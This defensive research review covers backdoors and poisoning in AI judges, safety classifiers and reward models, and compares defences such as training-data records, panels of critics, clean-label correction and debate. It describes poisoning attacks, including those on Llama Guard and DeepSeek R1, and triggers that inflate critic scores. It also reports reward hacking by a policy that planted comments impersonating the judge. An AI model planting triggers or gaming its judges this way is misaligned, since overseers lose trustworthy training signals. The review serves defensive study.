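Attackers who can only poison data are weaker. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that they cannot plant a trigger-recognition rule that is easy to install but infeasible for a defender to reconstruct. If a model can learn the rule from labelled examples, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. The argument extends to poisoned preference pairs like those of Rando and Tramèr.

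Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's model applied it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule used secret weights for all 16 positions, neither did better than chance. The attacker's model had memorised many training examples without learning the rule.

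The proof assumes that the defender has representative examples of triggered inputs, and getting those examples is the auditor's main difficulty. In one test, Kaneko obtained usable examples with an existing tool that searches a model for triggers. The method worked when the trigger combined up to eight strings, but mostly failed with ten. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit weights directly or control the randomness of training, so a developer should worry more about an undetectable backdoor in downloaded weights than about one from a dishonest annotator.

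### Why judges and classifiers need tests of their own

A judge built from a chat model can be unsafe even if the chat model passed an audit, because the training that turns the model into a judge can add a backdoor. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites work by Bowers and colleagues in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to backdoor a constitutional classifier, a safety filter trained on examples generated from written rules. The classifier's overall robustness fell too little for attack testing to reveal the problem.

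The opposite question is whether a backdoor already in the base model survives this training. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists it among five research directions proposed by Kwon and colleagues. The answer could differ from what researchers have found for chat models. *How robust is monitoring against secret loyalties* argues that poisoned pretraining text could specifically describe classifiers ignoring content with a certain prefix, and that a backdoor of this kind might last longer than the ones researchers have tried so far. It also notes that ordinary refusal training already disrupts some backdoors, and that constitutional classifiers are trained more intensively.

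It is not yet clear whether backdoors survive later clean training. Clean refusal training removed the backdoor that Sanderson and colleagues planted during fine-tuning, but a backdoor from pretraining survived several stages of clean training in a 4B agent. Neither experiment involved building a classifier. If backdoors survive, one poisoned base model could compromise both a chat model and the classifier that checks it.

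Judges and classifiers also need different tests, because several of Lamerton and Roger's techniques rely on conversation. A classifier that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" cannot answer questions about its loyalties, so the auditor has to vary the input and watch for unexpected changes in the label.

The variations should include the format of the text, because a format can trigger a narrow weakness just as a secret word can. In *Rapid Poison* (2026), researchers poisoned 1% of the reference examples used to update the safety classifier Llama Guard 4. The classifier then wrongly flagged nearly all harmless questions in one targeted format, while its behavior on other formats changed little. An auditor who tests only one format could miss this.

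### Recording where training data came from

Forethought argues that AI companies should keep a tamper-proof record of all the data used to train a model, audit the finished model, and stop anyone from swapping it for another version. The record would make it harder for an intruder to insert data unnoticed, and investigators could use the saved data to guide their audits. Forethought expects that audits and protection against swapping won't be enough in the long run without such a record.

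Later experiments strengthen this case. In January 2026, the author thought black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time, but Lamerton and Roger's narrow loyalties evaded such audits. A record would also help with the two methods that need more information than an auditor usually has. Data attribution requires the original training examples, and Kaneko's defender needs examples of the trigger. A complete record would contain both, although nothing would mark the trigger examples as poisoned.

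A record shows where data came from, but not whether it can be trusted. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored the model DeepSeek R1 by placing malicious text in public code repositories. A perfect record would have listed those repositories as the source and given no reason for suspicion. It would also list a dishonest annotator as the source of their labels without revealing the dishonesty. Forethought warns that an attacker with access to a partly trained model might create harmless-looking data that steers the model, and suggests extra caution with anything generated during training, which in a self-improvement loop includes every answer, score and critique.

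For a critic, the record would also have to cover its weights, instructions, rubric and scores. *How robust is monitoring against secret loyalties* notes that the written rules people review may differ from the file the training system reads, so the record should prove that the two are identical. The random numbers used in training also need protection, because the attack on random Fourier features tampers with them and leaves the data untouched. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having the customer supply these numbers, or having several servers generate them together so that one dishonest server can't control the result.

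All this takes engineering work, which Forethought thinks companies may need to start well before the danger is serious. It still recommends slightly more research on defences that work without a full record (about 55% of the effort, against 40% for defences that use one), because companies may not have built such a record if superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Banerjee and Aarne consider data auditing, including records of origin, significantly underdeveloped and doubt that market incentives alone will get it funded. They propose voluntary US government standards and exercises in which security companies try to poison leading models.

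## Using several critics instead of one

A developer who cannot verify that any single critic is clean can use several and combine their scores. This protects well against one poisoned critic, but much less when the critics share an origin. Even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

### Five critics, one of them poisoned

Suppose five critics score a mediocre answer on a scale of 1 to 10, and without tampering they would give it 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6. The developer could take the mean or the median, or use a disagreement rule that flags and discards any score more than three points from the median, then averages the rest. The table shows what happens if one critic has a backdoor that makes it give a 10, and if three critics descend from the same backdoored model.

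| Critics | Scores | Mean | Median | Disagreement rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| One poisoned | 4, 5, 5, 6, 10 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Three with a poisoned ancestor | 4, 5, 10, 10, 10 | 7.8 | 10 | 10 |

Only the mean fails when one of the five critics is poisoned, but every rule fails when three are, and the disagreement rule also flags the two honest critics as faulty. A developer who had a person review every answer with widely differing scores would still get a warning, unless all five critics were descended from the same model.

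If each critic independently has a 10% chance of being compromised, the probability that at least three of the five are compromised is 0.9%. If three of them share an ancestor that has a 10% chance of being compromised, the probability is 10%, the same as with a single critic. *RoPoLL* (2026), a paper on panels of judges, states that majority votes in general are reliable only while fewer than half of the voters are corrupt. It adds that the 2024 panel design it builds on averages the scores, with no analysis of how averaging could fail.

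Even below that limit, adversarial judges can shift the median. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) takes the median of five judges and concludes that two adversarial judges cannot corrupt the verdict, because the result equals the median of the other three. That claim is too strong. If the three honest judges give harm scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and the two adversaries give 1, the median of all five is 0.6, while the honest judges' median is 0.2. The adversaries cannot push the result outside the range of honest scores, but they can move it to either end of that range.

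A small shift in the combined score may be all an attacker needs in a training loop. Suppose eight answers are equally good, and four honest critics that differ in strictness score each one 4, 5, 6 and 7. A fifth, poisoned critic gives 5 normally and 10 when the answer contains a trigger. The trigger raises the mean from 5.4 to 6.4 and the median from 5 to 6. If two of the eight answers contain the trigger, GRPO gives those two an advantage of +1.73 with either the mean or the median, so the median offers no protection in this case. The median would protect completely if the honest critics all gave the same score, which happens more often on a coarse scale.

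*DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, has three judges mark whether an answer meets each small requirement, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If their verdicts are 1, 1 and 0, the median is 1 and the mean is 0.67. The benchmark excludes any judge from the same vendor as the model under test and averages the remaining two, so a poisoned judge would then control half the score.

### Different models with the same mistakes

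Whether redundancy helps depends on how independent the critics are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. On questions with two options, unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time agree 82% of the time. If two models with that accuracy agree 91% of the time, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option, and it doesn't count two different wrong answers as agreement.

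In one study, nine AI judges marked answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without a reference answer. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The correlation between a judge's marks and its similarity to the model being marked was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for the models' accuracy. In a separate analysis of 130 models, mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose, even among models from different developers.

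The evidence is correlational, as Goel and colleagues acknowledge, but a larger study found the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies with different architectures.

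A shared origin can be hard to identify. In that study, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. A developer who bought critics from two companies to get independent opinions could end up with two copies of nearly the same model.

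Researchers have since tried to express the loss of independence as a number of votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

If ρ is zero, this equals k. It never exceeds 1/ρ, however many judges the developer adds. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models, from seven families, that classified how pairs of sentences relate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied judges that pick the better of two answers, the kind of verdict developers use for preference training. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data.

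| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five small open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six leading and five small models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

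Kohli's panel was right on 72% of items, compared with about 94% if judges with the same individual error patterns had voted independently. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. People disagree on many of the items, so the error rates overstate what a developer would see on clear-cut questions, but the effective number of votes was also about two on ordinary preference pairs.

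Using judges from different vendors did not remove the correlation between them. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies. In *SynthAVE*, changing the model family lowered the correlation more than changing the prompt did, with a correlation of 0.34 between families and 0.53 within them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language-model judges and a different kind of model built for making decisions.

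Hossain and colleagues got the most independent evidence from a panel that mixed strong and weak judges. They say in their introduction that this panel was also the most accurate, but on one of the two datasets it judged 91.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

None of these studies included a poisoned judge, and a count of effective votes is little help in detecting backdoors. Two judges can make unrelated mistakes on ordinary questions and still respond to the same trigger because both trained on the same poisoned web pages. The count can also rise when a group of judges fails together. Hossain and colleagues simulated this by reversing the reference answers on pairs where the judges most swayed by answer order had strongly backed the wrong answer. With 20% of the pairs reversed, the majority was right on only 79% of the pairs where its confidence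 was highest. Yet the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

Counting only votes from judges outside the suspect group raised that 79% to 81%, but a developer would first have to work out which judges were in the group. Preferences hidden in lists of numbers did not reliably pass from a judge of another model family, so for these, where the critics come from may matter more than how many there are.

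### Reward models with a common pretraining run

The same weakness had appeared earlier in reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether an ensemble, or group, of reward models could prevent reward hacking. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed between the five. They then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data but disagreed much more about answers that a policy had optimised for one of them.

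Reward models need a common scale before their scores can be combined. The pairwise loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to all of a model's scores for one prompt doesn't change the loss. One model might score every answer near 0 and another near 50, and the median of their scores would be meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

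They then compared single reward models with ensembles of five. On a summarisation task, each single model or ensemble picked the best of many candidate summaries, and a larger reward model compared the pick with an ordinary summary. Picks by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time. Picks by an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run won 87.3%, and picks by one whose members came from five separate pretraining runs won 90%. Whether an ensemble combined its scores by the mean, the median or a more cautious rule made little difference.

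Separate runs did not stop every reward hack. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. In the summarisation task, summaries doubled in length. All five reward models favoured these changes, so no rule based on disagreement between them could detect the problem. The researchers suggest that the policy had moved so far from the training data that every reward model was extrapolating in the same wrong direction.

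The experiment suggests that reward models fine-tuned from one base model would all inherit a backdoor in that base. Pretraining the critics separately would keep an attack on one set of weights from reaching all of them, but would not necessarily protect them from poisoned text in a corpus they all use. Later designs have mostly moved towards more sharing between critics. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that save computation by sharing most of the critics' weights, either by attaching several small scoring heads to one model or by training small sets of added weights. A backdoor in the shared weights could affect every vote, and merging judges' weights carries the same risk.

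### Why some source of reward has to be trustworthy

If all the critics could be corrupt, no way of combining them is safe. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a version of this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* for an agent that sees only a reward that may be false. Suppose the true reward in each situation is a number R between 0 and 1. There is always another possible world where the true reward is 1 − R, and some form of corruption makes the two worlds look identical to the agent. An agent that collects a total true reward of G over t steps in one world collects t − G in the other, so it can't do well in both. Without further assumptions, any agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

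The same ambiguity affects preference labels. If a judge ranks answer A above answer B, either A is better and the judge is honest, or B is better and the judge reverses its labels. More labels from the same judge cannot show which is true.

Everitt and colleagues showed that an agent can check for false rewards if it can learn about a situation without being in it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a situation only by being in it, so it has no other evidence against which to check a falsely high reward. For example, a house robot's reward sensor might short-circuit in the shower and give a falsely high reading. The robot could check that reading if it also had another source of information about the shower, such as a person's careful evaluation. If at most q vantage points are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward by observing each situation either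 from one vantage point known to be safe or from more than 2q others, since most of those others will then be uncorrupted.

By the corresponding rule for critics, a panel needs at least 2q + 1 members to withstand q corrupt ones, so five critics can withstand two. If three critics share an ancestor, the developer should plan for q = 3 and use at least seven critics, and the other four must be honest. The theorem also assumes that uncorrupted observations are exactly right and therefore agree. Honest critics make errors and disagree, so real panels offer weaker protection than the theorem implies. With one trusted source, honest critics don't need to outnumber corrupt ones, provided that the source covers the cases the attacker cares about.

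### Correcting feedback with a few clean labels

A small set of carefully checked labels can serve as that trusted source. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a set to correct a much larger amount of unreliable feedback. Each example is one answer labeled good or bad. The method estimates two error rates for every answer x: μ(x), the chance that a truly good answer was labeled "bad", and ν(x), the chance that a truly bad one was labeled "good".

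It estimates these rates by adjusting the unreliable labels until, taken together with the texts they belong to, they resemble the clean set as closely as possible. It then trains the reward model with a corrected loss. For an answer with the label "good", this is

corrected loss = [ (1 − ν)·loss(good) − μ·loss(bad) ] / (1 − μ − ν)

If μ is 0.1 and ν is 0.2, the corrected loss is 1.14 times the loss for "good" minus 0.14 times the loss for "bad". Its average over the random errors equals the loss from the true label, as long as the estimated rates are right and μ + ν is below 1.

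Pan and colleagues corrupted all but 5% of the training labels in three public datasets. They measured R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward model explains. A negative R² means the model predicts worse than always guessing the average.

| Dataset | No correction | Best rival method | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.187 | 0.291 | 0.343 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.383 | 0.470 | 0.483 |
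| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.652 | 0.771 | 0.803 |

The reward models were also used to train Qwen3-8B with GRPO. Its safety score on HarmBench was 0.794 with CleanRM, compared with 0.749 with the best competing method and 0.665 without correction.

The noise in these tests was random, not adversarially chosen to plant a behaviour. The researchers trained a separate model on the clean labels and flipped labels at random, with probabilities that depended on that model's predictions. This makes some labels less reliable than others, as in real data.

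A backdoor would break the conditions of the proof. If a poisoned judge reverses every label when a trigger appears, μ and ν are both 1 for those answers, so their sum is 2. CleanRM's estimator also needs examples to learn from. If one answer in 10,000 contains the trigger, a clean set of 2,000 answers has an 82% chance of containing none, and there would then be no direct evidence that the judge behaves differently on triggered answers.

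Clean labels are more useful if experts recheck a random sample of the same data the attacker poisoned. Rando and Tramèr's smallest attack reversed 212 of 42,500 pairs, so rechecking 5% of the data would uncover about 11 of them. If the experts also disagreed with a fifth of the ordinary labels, those 11 would be hidden among more than 400 other disagreements. But all 11 would contain the same odd word, so an investigator who searched the disagreements for common features might find it.

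### Setting a second model against the first

A second critic can also help by arguing instead of voting. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a judge, which may be weaker than either of them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate at Google DeepMind with competition-style mathematics problems. One debater, the solver, writes a solution, and the other, the challenger, writes a short critique of it. The judge then decides whether the solver's final answer is right.

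Both debaters are the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with different instructions, and training updates their shared weights. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays frozen and votes eight times on each debate. Each debater's reward is its share of the votes, so if the solver wins six of the eight, it gets 0.75 and the challenger gets 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

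Without a challenger, the policy quickly learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a reviewer. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a challenger, the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak, which was slightly higher at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training with an automatic answer checker reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the checker.

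The stability may matter more than the two points, because a developer without correct answers to check against can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The challenger's reward stopped rising fairly early. To find out why, Kenton and colleagues trained it on fixed solutions with access to the correct answers. It learned well when the task was to classify each solution as right or wrong, but slowly when it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The challenger could therefore learn to recognise errors, and the researchers suspect that the judge was too noisy or too hard to sway to reward good critiques consistently.

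The challenger could also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also cut short some explanations that might have helped. The researchers think debate training will lead to such exploitation unless developers restrict the debaters.

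All of this concerns a policy that exploits accidental weaknesses in an honest judge, but a poisoned judge is a different problem. If a trigger makes the judge side with the solver whatever the critique says, the challenger cannot win, and its objections do not discourage use of the trigger. If the judge instead favours whichever debater uses a certain phrase, both roles earn reward for using it. Their advantages might cancel in the verdict, but the shared model would still learn to use the phrase.

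A poisoned challenger could withhold objections to solutions that serve the attacker. The reward discourages this when the judge would have accepted the objection, because the challenger loses votes by withholding it. But if the judge considers only whether the final answer is right, the challenger has no votes to gain by pointing out a planted product recommendation. And when the debaters share weights, as here, a backdoor in one is also in the other.

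In the closest experiment, researchers gave debaters misleading instructions instead of altered weights. A solver told to give wrong answers soon learned to ignore the instructions, because correct answers earned more reward. A challenger told to mislead kept inventing errors against a deliberately weakened judge, which accepted its claims. The solver's accuracy still improved about as much as with an ordinary challenger. The researchers call this a relatively mild test and leave learned misalignment to future work.

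### What extra critics cost

A training run with 10,000 prompts and eight attempts at each needs 80,000 evaluations with one critic and 400,000 with five. Many of the extra evaluations may add little, since the first five judges in Kohli's panel provided 90% of the independence of all nine. Debate requires the challenger to write more text and takes more training steps to reach its peak. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver.

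Disagreement rules also raise many false alarms, because unpoisoned critics often disagree. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on only 319 of 1,000 items, so a rule that flagged any disagreement would have sent the other 681 to a person. A looser rule raises fewer alarms but can miss a cautious attacker. In the example with five critics, a poisoned critic that gave an 8 instead of a 10 would stay within the three-point limit.

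Voting can also overrule a critic that is right. On one of Kohli's datasets, the best single judge was right on 84.2% of items and the panel on only 77.7%, although a developer would need trusted labels to identify that judge. Hossain and colleagues examined 319 preference pairs on which the majority of their ten judges was wrong. For 104 of them, removing one group of judges with similar errors made the majority right. If most critics on a panel share a poisoned ancestor, the one that disagrees may be the only clean one, and taking the median discards its score.

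Taking the lowest score instead would prevent an inflated result unless every critic inflated its score. In the case with three poisoned critics, the result would be 4 instead of 10. But a single poisoned critic could then suppress any answer by giving it a 1, which an attacker could use, for instance, to train a model to stop refusing certain requests. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the minimum generally worked worse than the other rules when nobody had tampered with the reward models.
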